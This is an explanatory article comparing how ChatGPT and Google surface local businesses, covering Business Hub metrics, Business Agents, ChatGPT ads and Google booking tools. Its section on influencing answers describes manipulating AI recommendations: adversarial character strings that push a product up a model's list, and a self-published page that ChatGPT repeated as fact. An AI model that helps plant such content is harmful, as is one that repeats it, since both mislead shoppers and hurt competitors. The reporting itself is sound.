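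Batteries Plus Bulbs, which topped the search ranking, appeared in Google's top three 92.3% of the time. Gemini recommended 38.4% of its branches, about twice the retail average, but ChatGPT recommended only 3.4% of them, a third of the retail average. SOCi generally explains such cases by saying the business has neglected other sites, but it found every Batteries Plus location it looked for on Yelp and almost all of them on Facebook. Culver's did well on both Google and ChatGPT.

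These two chains rank differently on Yelp. Culver's appeared on the first page of Yelp's results 86.7% of the time, compared with a restaurant average of 36.0%, while Batteries Plus did slightly worse there than the average retailer. Liberty Tax, SOCi's example from financial services, fits the same pattern, with a strong position on Google, a weak one on Yelp and an ordinary rate in ChatGPT. Three chains from three industries are too few to establish that ChatGPT follows Yelp, but SOCi could easily check this with the data it already has.

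The two systems agree more about the lowest-ranking businesses, so a business that does badly on Google has no particular reason to expect better results on ChatGPT. Transamerica, an insurer whose agents averaged 3.4 stars, appeared in Google's top three 3.6% of the time and almost never in AI recommendations.

SOCi's report also gives an example of how the results can differ. Someone in the Sacramento area wanted running shoes for narrow feet and high arches. Google's top three were a branch of Fleet Feet with 1,700 reviews, an arch-support shop with 504, and a shop called Wild Runners with a perfect rating from 42 reviews. ChatGPT recommended only Fleet Feet, listing three branches, on the grounds that the staff analyse customers' gait and fit the shoes. This answered the question better, since the review Google showed with its Fleet Feet result praised the range for very wide feet. However,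 it left out Wild Runners in favour of two more branches of a competitor.

### Different answers to the same question

ChatGPT can list different businesses each time it is asked the same question, though most of these comparisons treat an assistant's answer as fixed. Language models generate text partly at random, and the web search behind an answer may return different pages.

Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the marketing software company SparkToro, reports the best-known measurement in *AIs are highly inconsistent when recommending brands or products* (2026). He and Patrick O'Donnell, whose company sells AI tracking, had about 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in all. The chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI would give the same list of brands twice was below one in 100, and the chance of the same list in the same order was closer to one in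 1,000. Some brands still appeared in most of the answers to a question, so how often a brand appears over many runs is a steadier measure than its rank in one.

Fishkin's questions were mostly about brands, and local answers may be more stable, at least in small towns. A list of five plumbers can't change very much in a town that has only eight, but it could change a great deal in Chicago.

Owners can therefore estimate how often ChatGPT names them by asking it the same question a couple of dozen times and counting. RecoRadar's 90 answers average six per business, which is enough to spot a business that ChatGPT always or never names, but not to tell one it names 40% of the time from one it names 60% of the time. SOCi doesn't report repeating its questions. With 350,000 locations, the randomness should largely cancel out in the overall averages, but it could easily distort the figures for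 a chain with 50 branches. Google's results vary too, mainly with the searcher's location, so two people on opposite sides of Wooster may see different plumbers.

### Attempts to influence the answers

People have long tried to manipulate local rankings. On Google, they usually buy reviews or add search terms to a business's name, changing "Miller & Sons" to "Miller & Sons Emergency Plumber Wooster", for example. Google forbids both. If an assistant reads web pages, people can also try to influence its recommendations by publishing pages of their own.

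Some of the methods that work are harmless. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) tested nine ways of rewriting web pages and measured how much of an AI-written answer then drew on each page, using 10,000 questions. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources raised a page's share of the answer by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, did little or nothing. The main test system was an older OpenAI model that read the top five Google results for each question, so rewriting could only help pages already in those results. A plumber who publishes his call-out charge and average response time is following much the same advice, and his customers benefit from the information.

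Other methods are closer to hacking. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju gave a model a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. They then used a computer search to find a string of apparently meaningless characters that would push one of the expensive machines up the list, and added it to that machine's page. The model went from hardly ever recommending the machine to usually putting it first. The attack needed access to the inner workings of the model, a small one that anyone could download. ChatGPT's current models are not open in this way, and OpenAI could filter out gibberish, so a florist is unlikely to lose customers to this method.

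A cruder approach has worked on ChatGPT itself. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. He had picked a subject nobody else had written about, so nothing online contradicted him. There probably aren't many web pages comparing the plumbers of Wooster either. If a plumber there publishes a list of the town's best plumbers with himself at the top, it may be one of the few sources ChatGPT finds. Claiming their profiles wouldn't protect his competitors, because they can correct the facts about their own businesses but not his opinion of them.

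Stone expects business owners to get messages that promise a top spot in ChatGPT for a fee. OpenAI sells ads, but not places in ChatGPT's answers. But because the answers vary so much, a seller who asks ChatGPT often enough can probably produce a screenshot in which the client comes first.

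## What each platform tells a business about its customers

Until November, an owner who wanted to know how often ChatGPT named her business had to ask it the same questions many times, or pay a company to do so. Business Hub now gives her OpenAI's own count of how often ChatGPT presented the business to real users and how often they clicked through to its website. It also shows roughly what they were asking about. Google tells owners considerably more, including how many people pressed the call button or asked for directions.

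### What Business Hub counts

In the launch announcement, which Schwartz (2026) quoted in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*, OpenAI promised owners the "number of mentions and website clicks a business receives" and discovery topics, which it defined as "common themes across conversations where their website is cited". Schwartz also listed profile views, but he was probably mistaken, since neither OpenAI's wording nor the descriptions by Sterling and Stone include them.

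According to Stone, who cites OpenAI's help centre, a local business gets a mention when its location appears as a result, and an online business gets one when ChatGPT cites its website. The business's name in plain text doesn't count. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, gives the same rule about names in *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*.

If ChatGPT says that two shops in town are good at resoling boots but doesn't show them on a map or link to them, that would not count as a mention for either shop, even though a customer could act on the advice. An online shop, however, gets a mention if ChatGPT cites its guide to cleaning suede, even in an answer that recommends a competitor's brush. The competitor may not get a mention for that recommendation.

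The count for online businesses could miss many of the times ChatGPT names them. BrightEdge's *ChatGPT Brand Mentions vs. Citations* analysed thousands of prompts and found that ChatGPT named an average of 2.4 brands per prompt but gave only 0.74 citations. If an online shop matched those averages, its count would miss about two-thirds of its mentions. This estimate is rough because ChatGPT also cites sites whose owners it never names, and because BrightEdge sells software for tracking mentions and citations.

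The rules differ, so 400 mentions of a restaurant don't measure the same thing as 400 mentions of an online shop. Neither rule obviously fits a florist who sells over the counter and also ships nationwide.

OpenAI draws discovery topics from conversations in which ChatGPT cites the business's website, so a barber without a website could get a mention every time his location appears and still see no topics.

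Stone reports that the figures are totals for the last 28 days. Before the launch, Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the e-commerce research firm Marketplace Pulse, described a chart of daily counts (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses*). OpenAI may have changed the design, or Business Hub may show both. Either way, recording the totals every four weeks would let an owner follow the figures over a year.

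### What OpenAI withholds

Owners never see individual conversations. Lacsina reported that OpenAI says it aggregates the figures to protect privacy. Business Hub reportedly shows the figures only once activity passes a minimum level.

Both rules are justified because people tell ChatGPT more than they would type into a search box. Someone might ask for a divorce lawyer, explain that her husband reads her email, and name the town. If the lawyer could read that prompt, he might recognise her. Even a summary could identify her if it covered only her conversation, so aggregation protects customers only when each summary covers a minimum number of conversations.

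The minimum is hardest on small businesses. A national retailer will pass almost any threshold, but a village bookshop might fall short, and its owner would then have trouble telling whether nobody had asked about bookshops or too few people had. Stone warns that a new profile may show nothing for a while.

Business Hub also hides the prompts behind each mention, as Rijo (2026) confirmed in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*. Kaziukėnas had said before the launch that it wouldn't show how a business ranked against competitors either, and that owners therefore couldn't tell why their numbers rose or fell. If a bicycle shop's mentions double in April, ChatGPT may have started to favour it, or more people may be asking about bicycles because the weather has improved. To tell which, the owner would need to know how many people asked and how often ChatGPT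 showed other shops.

### What Google reports

Google gives owners of verified profiles a longer list of figures, for dates they choose. *Understand your Business Profile performance & insights* defines these figures, several of which measure something narrower than their names suggest.

Views are the number of people who looked at the profile on Search or Maps. Google counts a person at most once a day, though someone who looks on both a phone and a computer may count more than once. Calls are clicks on the call button, so Google can't tell whether anyone picked up. DBA Platform's *What are the definitions of the Google Business Profile Performance Metrics?* points out that the count also misses customers who dial the number by hand. Google adjusts the count of direction requests for repeated taps, cancellations and spam. Bookings are the only figure on the list that records a completed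 transaction, and Google can report them only if the business takes bookings through an outside provider.

Google also shows owners the search terms that brought up their profile, and updates them at the start of each month. A plumber can learn that people found him by searching for "water heater repair", and add a page about water heaters to his website. OpenAI's discovery topics serve a similar purpose but give only the general theme. Google has its own privacy rule, which replaces the exact count for a rare term with an upper limit, such as "fewer than 15".

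Depending on the business, Google may also report message conversations, clicks on the menu, and views of products sold at the location. Hotels can compare their prices with those of other hotels that users viewed. A company with many branches can download the figures for all of them in one spreadsheet.

Google's totals include people who came through its ads as well as its unpaid results. A shop that starts advertising may see its views and calls rise even if its unpaid position hasn't changed. According to Schwartz, Business Hub's figures appear to cover only unpaid answers.

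The table compares what an owner can learn about each thing a customer might do.

| Customer's action | Business Hub | Google Business Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question or searches | General topics, if ChatGPT cites the website | Search terms |
| Sees the business in an answer or result | Yes, as a mention | Only if the person views the profile |
| Clicks through to the website | Yes | Yes |
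| Presses a call button | No | Yes |
| Dials the number by hand | No | No |
| Asks for directions | No | Yes |
| Makes a booking | No | Yes, through a booking provider |
| Walks in | No | No |
| Buys something in the shop | No | No |

Both companies know more about customers than they tell businesses. Google can detect visits, since it uses phone location data to show when a shop is usually busy, but it doesn't give owners a count. OpenAI has users' conversations, in which someone may well say that they went to a restaurant and hated it.

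### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, the owner of an Ohio bicycle shop has claimed its ChatGPT business profile. In 28 days, the shop gets 400 mentions and 12 website clicks, so its click rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.

That rate is close to the few real or published figures. Rijo described an example dashboard with 690 mentions and 24 clicks, a rate of 3.5%. He also cited an account of a confidential OpenAI report for publishers, in which one large publisher's top page appeared in 185,000 conversations in a month and got 3,800 clicks, or about 2%. That report counted the page once per conversation, however often it appeared. If Business Hub counts every appearance, a customer who asks three follow-up questions about the bicycle shop could add several mentions and lower the rate.

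The shop can infer very little about sales from the 3% click rate. Business Hub could show 400 mentions and 12 clicks if all the clicks came from students who compared prices and bought nothing. It could show the same figures if eight people clicked to check repair prices and later brought in their bicycles, while 20 more read the address in ChatGPT's answer and walked in without clicking. The shop could take $2,000 from those 28 customers.

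Rijo noted that a click doesn't confirm a visit, since the user may close the page before it loads. A total of 12 clicks is also so small that chance alone would move it between about 6 and 19 from one 28-day period to the next, even if nothing about the shop or its customers changed. An owner who rewrites her description and sees clicks rise from 12 to 17 has no good reason to credit the rewrite.

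Now suppose that Google reports 1,000 views and 50 website clicks for the same shop over the same 28 days, a click rate of 5%. This is higher than ChatGPT's 3%, but Google's users aren't necessarily keener, because Google's 1,000 are people who looked at the profile, while OpenAI's 400 are appearances in answers, many of which the user may have skimmed past. If users opened the shop's ChatGPT profile on 100 of those occasions, and all 12 clicks came from there, the same 12 clicks would give a rate of 12% per opened profile, more than twice Google's.

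Forrester (2026) makes the same point in *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility* about the reports these companies give website owners, and he says the reports will never agree. The bicycle shop's owner shouldn't add her 400 mentions to her 1,000 views either, since the total wouldn't be a count of people, answers or anything else.

### Following a customer further

Online sellers can fill in much of what Business Hub leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, ChatGPT adds a tag to its links that identifies it as the source. Ordinary website analytics software can use the tag to show which pages those visitors opened and, if the shop has set this up, whether they placed an order. The software's count won't exactly match Business Hub's, because some visitors block analytics.

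A tagged link can't track customers who never click it. The bicycle shop's owner could ask people at the till how they found her, but many will have forgotten, and some will say only "online" without naming the platform.

Many customers probably use both services. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a shop that repairs electric bicycles, then type the shop's name into Google Maps to get there. Business Hub would record one mention and no click. Google would record a view, a search for the shop's name and a request for directions. An owner who compared the two reports would naturally conclude that Google had brought her the customer, even though ChatGPT had recommended the shop.

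The rivalry is hard to judge from owners' figures, because ChatGPT could influence a growing share of choices while Google's count of requests for directions stayed the same or even rose. Search terms can help, since customers who have already chosen a shop search for it by name. If those searches increase while searches for "bike repair near me" decline, people may be choosing the shop before they look it up on Google. ChatGPT may have led them to it, but they may also have heard about it from a friend or seen its new sign.

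### How useful the figures are

Sterling's complaint that the data is thin is fair. Business Hub gives a business two totals and some topics, and neither total counts customer visits to a local shop. Neely also called the insights thin and saw a reasonable case for waiting, but he still recommended claiming a profile because it costs almost nothing. OpenAI can measure more, since it lets advertisers track purchases and sign-ups after a click.

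Stone and Rijo put more weight on where the numbers come from. A company that sells AI tracking can ask ChatGPT a thousand test questions and report how often it names a business, but the company has to guess which questions real customers ask and how many customers ask them, while OpenAI knows both. Sterling himself called this the first data OpenAI had offered outside advertising. That is slightly too generous, because a small group of publishers had received reports earlier, but ordinary businesses had nothing.

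For an online shop, the new figures are more useful than Sterling's description suggests. Mentions show whether ChatGPT is using the shop's website, clicks show whether users follow the links, and the shop's own analytics can show what those users do on the site. If mentions are high and clicks are low, ChatGPT may be answering customers' questions so fully that they don't need to visit, or it may be citing the shop while recommending something else. The discovery topics could help the owner tell which is happening.

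ChatGPT tells a local business fairly little about its customers. The most useful result may be a near-zero total for the number of times ChatGPT showed a restaurant that does well on Google, provided the profile is old enough and the total isn't missing because of the threshold. The owner would then know that ChatGPT rarely shows her location, and could check whether her listings on other sites are out of date. If the total were 400, she would know that ChatGPT shows the restaurant, but she would have to find out for herself how many customers came.

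## Business Agents and advertising in ChatGPT

A Business Agent lets an online shop answer customers' questions inside ChatGPT, before they decide whether to visit the shop's website. OpenAI also sells ads that open the agent, so the agent serves as both customer service and advertising.

OpenAI is gradually giving eligible American online sellers and service firms access to Business Agents. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* that when he tried to open the agent builder in the first week, he saw a notice that it wasn't available for his business yet.

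### How a business sets up an agent

After claiming its profile, a business builds, tests and launches its agent. OpenAI says the agent answers from information the business supplies about its products and policies, "using guidelines you control". A shoe shop might tell its agent to suggest a wide fitting to anyone who mentions bunions, or to refer customers with damaged goods to a phone line.

Lily Ray, a search consultant who got early access, wrote that the builder pulled many of its suggestions from her website, so setting up an agent took little effort. The fullest description dates from July, when Kaziukėnas found an unfinished version in the software OpenAI provides to advertisers. In his account, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026), OpenAI would copy the business's website to work out what customers usually ask, and the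 business would then write instructions. The business could also connect a product feed or other sources of live data, and have the agent collect customers' details through a form. The agent used the same underlying technology as custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. OpenAI may have changed some of this before November.

An agent built from a website can repeat the website's mistakes. Many shops have an old delivery page that their site menus no longer link to, and the builder could include it along with the current one. The best questions for testing the agent are probably the ones staff hear every week, because the owner already knows the right answers.

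### What the customer and the business see

If a business has an agent, its ChatGPT profile shows a "Start chat" button that opens a separate, labelled conversation. Constantin reported that agents must say they are AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. They also need the user's explicit approval to make a purchase or share personal data.

Kaziukėnas tried one of the first agents, from the American online pet shop Chewy. He asked for dog toys, and the agent refused because it had no live product catalogue connected. Schwartz tried the same query and couldn't reproduce the result. One trial in the first week isn't enough to judge how well agents work in general, but it suggests that an agent without a product feed can't do much to help shoppers.

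The business can't read these conversations and sees only overall usage trends. That protects customers, but an owner can't check what her agent has told them. She could correct a shop assistant on the spot if she overheard him giving a customer the wrong returns policy, but if her agent makes the same mistake, she may not find out until someone complains.

### A question about returns

In a hypothetical example, a shopper in Denver asks ChatGPT for waterproof walking boots under $150. ChatGPT names three shops, and she opens the profile of one, an online shoe shop in Oregon. She starts a chat with the shop's agent and asks whether she can return the boots if they pinch after she wears them around the house for an evening.

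The shop takes returns within 30 days if the soles are clean, charges $8 for the return label, and doesn't accept returns on clearance items. An agent with this policy can tell her that wearing the boots indoors is fine, that a return would cost her $8, and that she should check they aren't on clearance. If she is happy with that, she follows a link to the shop's website and pays there, without having to read the returns page or email the shop.

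The agent is less useful for deciding whether to buy these boots. If she asks whether they run small, it may answer from the shop's size chart, which lists them as true to size. ChatGPT might find 40 reviewers on other sites who had to go up half a size. If she asks for something cheaper, the agent will presumably suggest another boot from the same shop, while ChatGPT could find the identical boot elsewhere for $20 less.

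None of the reported rules requires an agent to mention competitors or bad reviews, and few people would expect a shop assistant to do so. But both conversations take place in ChatGPT, probably in a similar tone, so the shopper could easily mistake the agent's sales advice for an independent comparison. OpenAI's label helps only if she notices it. She would do best to ask the agent about the shop's policies and use ChatGPT itself for questions about the boots.

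### When the agent is wrong

Now suppose the shop used to allow 60 days for returns, and its agent still uses the old page. The shopper sends the boots back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her.

A customer with a complaint about what a shop's Business Agent told her would probably have to take it up with the shop. OpenAI's service terms group Business Agents with third-party GPTs, except where OpenAI identifies itself as the builder. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't intend to take responsibility for what a shop's agent tells people, though the terms alone may not determine who is liable.

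In the closest well-known case, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer. The decision doesn't bind American courts. A shop might also argue that its agent runs on OpenAI's service and not on its own website, but that defence seems weak when the shop wrote the agent's instructions and chose to launch it.

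The shopper may also have better evidence than the shop, because she can save the conversation and the shop can't see it. An honest shop would have to trust her screenshot, which a dishonest customer could fake. For one pair of boots, the sensible response is to refund her and fix the page.

### The end of Instant Checkout

The shopper pays on the shop's own website because OpenAI gave up its first attempt to take payment inside ChatGPT. The company launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 with Stripe, a payments company. *OpenAI Equips ChatGPT With Online Shopping Capabilities* (Bowden, 2025) reports that American users could buy single items from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. They pressed "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details without leaving the chat. OpenAI planned to add Shopify merchants such as Glossier and Steve Madden,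 multi-item orders, and more countries. It also published the system's technical rules for other developers to use. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale.

Some marketers questioned from the start how ChatGPT ranked products and what they would learn about customers' searches, according to Digiday's *‘It’s like Google all over again’*. OpenAI described data sharing as "minimal", since merchants got only what they needed to complete the order. A shop could therefore sell a pair of boots without learning what the customer had asked for or which other boots she had considered.

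In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout and let merchants use their own checkouts, saying the first version wasn't flexible enough. Customers also seem to have disliked it. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two groups may have been looking at different products, but the gap is large. Instant Checkout also sold only one item at a time, which suits a handmade mug from Etsy better than a week's shopping from Walmart.

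The shop benefits when customers are sent to its website because it can offer socks with the boots, invite customers to join its mailing list, and see which pages they read. But OpenAI loses its fee and now earns nothing from an unpaid referral, however much the customer spends, so it has more reason to sell ads.

OpenAI hasn't given up on payments altogether. It is building a way for agents to pay through Visa, according to Constantin, and its *Terms & policies* page lists terms for a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. So Neely's claim that agents increasingly complete the purchase could still prove right.

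### How ChatGPT ads work

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026, three days later than it had told marketers, according to Digiday's *‘Being very careful’*. The ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that only American users of the free and cheapest paid plans saw them.

The first ads were far too expensive for most small businesses. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* put the price at $60 per thousand views and reported that OpenAI asked some advertisers to commit at least $200,000. If one view in 100 led to a click, each click would cost $6. If one in 20 of the people who clicked then bought boots, a shoe shop would pay $120 in advertising for each sale, nearly the price of the boots.

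Advertisers can now buy ads themselves through OpenAI's Ads Manager and bid per click or per thousand views, according to *Ads in ChatGPT* (Torossian, 2026). Paying per click is safer for a small shop because it pays nothing if no one clicks the ad. Businesses also usually buy search ads this way. Digiday had reported that paying by views made the returns from early ChatGPT ads harder to predict.

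An advertiser can run a standard campaign or one based on its product feed. Since September, OpenAI has also been testing Sponsored Agents, ads that open a conversation with the business's agent. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents along with tools that draft ads from a few prompts, and connections to Shopify and to HubSpot, which makes customer-record software.

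With a Sponsored Agent, the shop in Oregon could pay to appear below an answer about walking boots even if ChatGPT hadn't recommended it. A shopper who clicked the ad could immediately ask the agent about returns. But she would have to click again to reach the website and buy anything, and some people will leave at each step. The shop couldn't read the conversation to learn why. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on whether sending shoppers to an agent produces more sales than sending them to an ordinary web page, so a shop would have to run both kinds of ad and compare its sales.

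OpenAI also issues ad credits under separate Ad Credit Terms. Advertising platforms often require new customers to spend some of their own money first and to use the credit by a deadline. A shop should check for both conditions before setting a budget.

When OpenAI announced its advertising plans, it said it wouldn't show ads to users under 18 or next to sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, according to Digiday. If OpenAI applies the topic restriction broadly, a dentist might be unable to advertise to someone who asks ChatGPT about toothache.

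### How big the advertising business is

OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries by 21 October, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total as 83, probably by mistake, since it also said that OpenAI had added 26 countries to an earlier 63.

The Information reported that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. OpenAI says more than 100,000 "have run campaigns" since February, a count that would include businesses that tried one campaign and left.

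At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate. That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, but an average of $50,000 for each of 20,000 advertisers, so large brands were probably still supplying most of the money.

OpenAI wants more small advertisers. In *OpenAI Targets Smaller Advertisers With New ChatGPT Ads*, Gehan cited a person who had spoken with OpenAI executives as saying that local businesses such as car washes and dry cleaners were a priority. Gehan wrote that the push puts OpenAI in direct competition with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

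The early evidence doesn't show advertisers leaving Google either. During the first test, Digiday found that few marketers expected to pay for ChatGPT ads out of their Google budgets, and many were trying to spend more on Google. Most of these marketers represented big brands, and they spoke before OpenAI opened its system to smaller firms. A dry cleaner with $300 a month for advertising may well have to choose between Google and ChatGPT.

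### Whether free profiles will turn into a paid channel

Neely bases his warning that free listings become paid channels on two examples, Google My Business and online marketplaces, where listings became as important as a retailer's own website. He writes that businesses that ignored them "ended up renting their own visibility back at a higher price". He gives no figures for either example.

In 2012 Google turned its free product search into Google Shopping, which showed only products from merchants who paid. Facebook let businesses create free pages, but over time their posts reached fewer of their followers, while Facebook sold ads that reached more. The advertising agency Ogilvy studied about 100 brands' pages and found that the average post reached 12% of followers in October 2013 and 6% four months later.

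But free listings don't always become paid. Google let merchants back into Google Shopping for free in 2020, and its business profiles are still free.

Even if Neely is right about where ChatGPT is heading, claiming a profile early won't necessarily save a business money later. Facebook's changes also hurt companies that had spent years collecting followers. His argument is a better reason to avoid depending on ChatGPT than to join Business Hub early.

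OpenAI responds that it keeps ads separate from answers. It promises to label sponsored placements and says that paying doesn't change how often ChatGPT recommends a business. OpenAI also sold ads for nine months before it let businesses claim profiles, and it tested agents as a paid format before offering them for free, which is not the order Neely describes. His prediction could still prove right, because free agents could lead businesses to buy ads. Digiday described marketers as first learning how to get recommended without paying, then working out when to buy a place in the conversation.

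Neely could be right even if OpenAI keeps its promise not to let money influence answers. Google doesn't sell places in its unpaid local results either, but ads push those results down the page. If OpenAI showed several large ads with every answer, ChatGPT could recommend the shoe shop as often as before and the shop could still get fewer customers. Its owner might then feel she had to advertise.

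The evidence that payment doesn't affect answers is mainly OpenAI's own statements. An outsider could test this by comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after a group of shops started advertising, with similar shops that didn't advertise as a control. ChatGPT's answers vary so much that reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often it names one shop would take roughly 400 answers in each period. The companies that already track ChatGPT's answers for clients could do this fairly cheaply.

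For some local businesses, a paid ad in ChatGPT is already easier to get than a free profile. For example, the owner of a new Ohio restaurant that ChatGPT doesn't yet list can't get a profile or a Business Agent, but she can apply to buy an ad.

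## Google's booking links, AI Mode and business tools

The owner of that new Ohio restaurant can already take reservations through Google. Since late November, she has also been able to choose which booking companies' buttons appear on her Google Business Profile. Google released this control and several booking features for customers in the few weeks before and after OpenAI's launch. The features help people book or buy, which ChatGPT users still have to do on the business's own website.

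### Control over booking links

A booking link takes a customer from a business's listing to a page where they can book an appointment or reservation. Google has shown booking buttons since 2017, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profiles With Bookable Services* (2024). An owner can add a link to her own booking page or sign up with a booking company that works with Google. Booking companies can also send Google links for the restaurants on their platforms. Such a link qualifies under Google's *Overview and Eligibility* if the restaurant has a physical location and the link leads to a page for that restaurant.

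With some booking companies, customers can book without visiting the business's website. According to Whitespark, the customer presses the booking button, then picks a service and an available time. Google fills in the form if the customer has signed in, and a confirmation page follows.

Booking companies can supply links themselves, so a profile may carry a button that the owner never asked for. Owners used to have to go through the booking company to remove one. In 2025, Google's instructions in *Set up bookings through a provider* were that owners who wanted to remove a "Join waitlist" button should unregister with the company that ran the waitlist.

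Owners could already add booking links to their profiles, and they can now turn third-party booking buttons off and back on themselves from the profile's dashboard. Lisa Landsman of Google announced the change in a post that Schwartz quoted in *Google Business Profiles Adds Third-Party Controls For Appointment Bookings & Dinner Reservations* (2026) on 23 November. The change came 13 days after OpenAI's launch and covers salons, clinics, fitness studios, local service businesses and restaurants. Her quoted remarks don't mention countries, but News Wire's *Google Business Profile now lets businesses hide booking partners* (2026) reported on 8 December that New Zealand businesses could use it.

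The control could save some businesses money. Suppose a booking site charges a salon 20% of a new client's first visit. If a client finds the salon on Google and books a $50 haircut through the site's button, the salon pays $10 for a customer who had already found it. The owner can now turn that button off and keep the link to her own calendar. She may lose some bookings, because, as Landsman pointed out, some customers have saved details or loyalty points with a particular booking app.

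ChatGPT business profiles don't seem to have an equivalent to Google's booking links. Lacsina lists the website as an editable detail but not a booking button, so a salon's profile can only lead to a booking page indirectly.

### How AI Mode answers a local request

AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation, opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025. Ask Maps, a similar feature in Google Maps, started in the United States and India on 12 March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out "Ask Maps" in Google Maps* (2026). Both run on Gemini, Google's family of language models.

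AI Mode splits a complicated request into several searches and runs them at the same time, a method Google calls "query fan-out". In one of Google's examples, a party of five wants to eat Cuban food and hear live music on a Saturday. The restaurants' profiles give the cuisine, address and opening hours. Evidence of live music probably comes from reviews, photos or the restaurants' websites. None of these shows whether a table is free, so AI Mode also checks reservation platforms. The customer gets a short list, with links to finish the booking through companies such as OpenTable and Resy.

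The restaurant's owner controls only some of this information. If a band plays there only on Fridays and a reviewer praises the music without naming the day, AI Mode could recommend the restaurant for live music on a Saturday. She can reduce this risk by putting the band's schedule on her website.

Google's product database, the Shopping Graph, contains listings from retailers' product feeds and the web. Since September, Merchant Center has shown retailers how their products match AI searches and which missing details to add, according to SEOFOMO's *The top SEO & AI Search News Of the Week* (2026). A shop could learn, for example, that its boots were missing from relevant answers because it hadn't marked them as waterproof. OpenAI's discovery topics are much vaguer. Mike Blumenthal, a local search consultant, found topics as broad as "local service providers" in a jeweller's account and nothing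 he could act on, according to Near Media's *ChatGPT's New Business Profiles, Google's Silent Review Bans* (2026).

Google has the profiles, map and reviews in its own systems, while ChatGPT gets most of its local information from elsewhere. That should help AI Mode give correct hours and addresses, although it will also repeat mistakes that owners make in their profiles. Google hasn't published how AI Mode weighs these sources, so an owner can't work out exactly why it left her business out of an answer.

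In the week of OpenAI's launch, Google's changes to AI Mode were mostly to the models behind it. AI search got a new default model, according to Southern's *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* (2026). Google also gave Pro subscribers access in AI Mode to its Gemini 4 Carbon model, which had been limited to the higher Ultra plan, as Schwartz reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (2026). A better model may improve the response to the Cuban restaurant request, but neither change gave customers a new way to book.

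### Booking, buying and phoning

How much Google can do for a customer depends on the type of business and the country. AI Mode can search for restaurant tables in countries including the United States, Britain, India, Canada and Australia. The feature became available in Japan on 6 November, with the local booking services Gurunavi, Ikyu and ebica, according to HelenTech's *Google 検索の AI モード、日本でもレストランの予約検索機能を提供開始* (2026).

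AI Mode also added booking buttons for home services such as plumbing in early November. Schwartz's *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration* (2026) names Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall Pro and Jobber as partners, with ServiceTitan to follow. Southern's *Google AI Mode Adds Booking & Quote Links For Home Services* (2026) reports that some of the links lead to a page for requesting a quote. This suits jobs that a plumber can't price before seeing them. What a business pays depends on the partner, because Angi and Thumbtack usually charge tradespeople for enquiries, while Housecall Pro and Jobber sell scheduling software by subscription.

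Google seems to be adding a "Continue on Google" button to its ordinary search results for hotels. The button leads to AI Mode, where customers can book with their Google account, as Schwartz reported on 19 November in *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* (2026).

Google also takes payment for some goods inside AI Mode. OpenAI tried this in ChatGPT and gave it up. In early November Google was extending these payments to Canada, starting with lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store Simons and some Shopify merchants, according to SEOFOMO's *This Week in SEO & AI Search* (2026). Customers pay with Google Pay. Ask Maps has offered food ordering since August. The orders go through Square and Toast, which supply restaurants with payment and ordering systems, according to PPC Land's *google maps gains food ordering through square and toast* (2026).

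Google can phone businesses as well. In 2018 it demonstrated Duplex, an automated caller that rang a hair salon and booked an appointment. By last summer it was offering to call nearby shops for people who needed something before a trip. On 16 November, Khorasani announced in *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (2026) that Ask Maps would find local appointments. It can look online for beauty, pet care, car and home repair appointments and call businesses for the user, according to Newsroom America's *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (2026).

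Automated phone calls let Google reach barbers who write their appointments in a paper diary. Owners can turn the calls off in their profile settings, but a barber without online booking would then lose the customers who came through them.

Google is launching appointment search in the United States first, with other regions to follow. Ask Maps is expanding to more than 30 European countries, including Britain, Germany and Spain, as Steele reported in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (2026). Someone in London can therefore ask it to suggest a barber but can't yet use it to find an open appointment.

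### A haircut for Saturday

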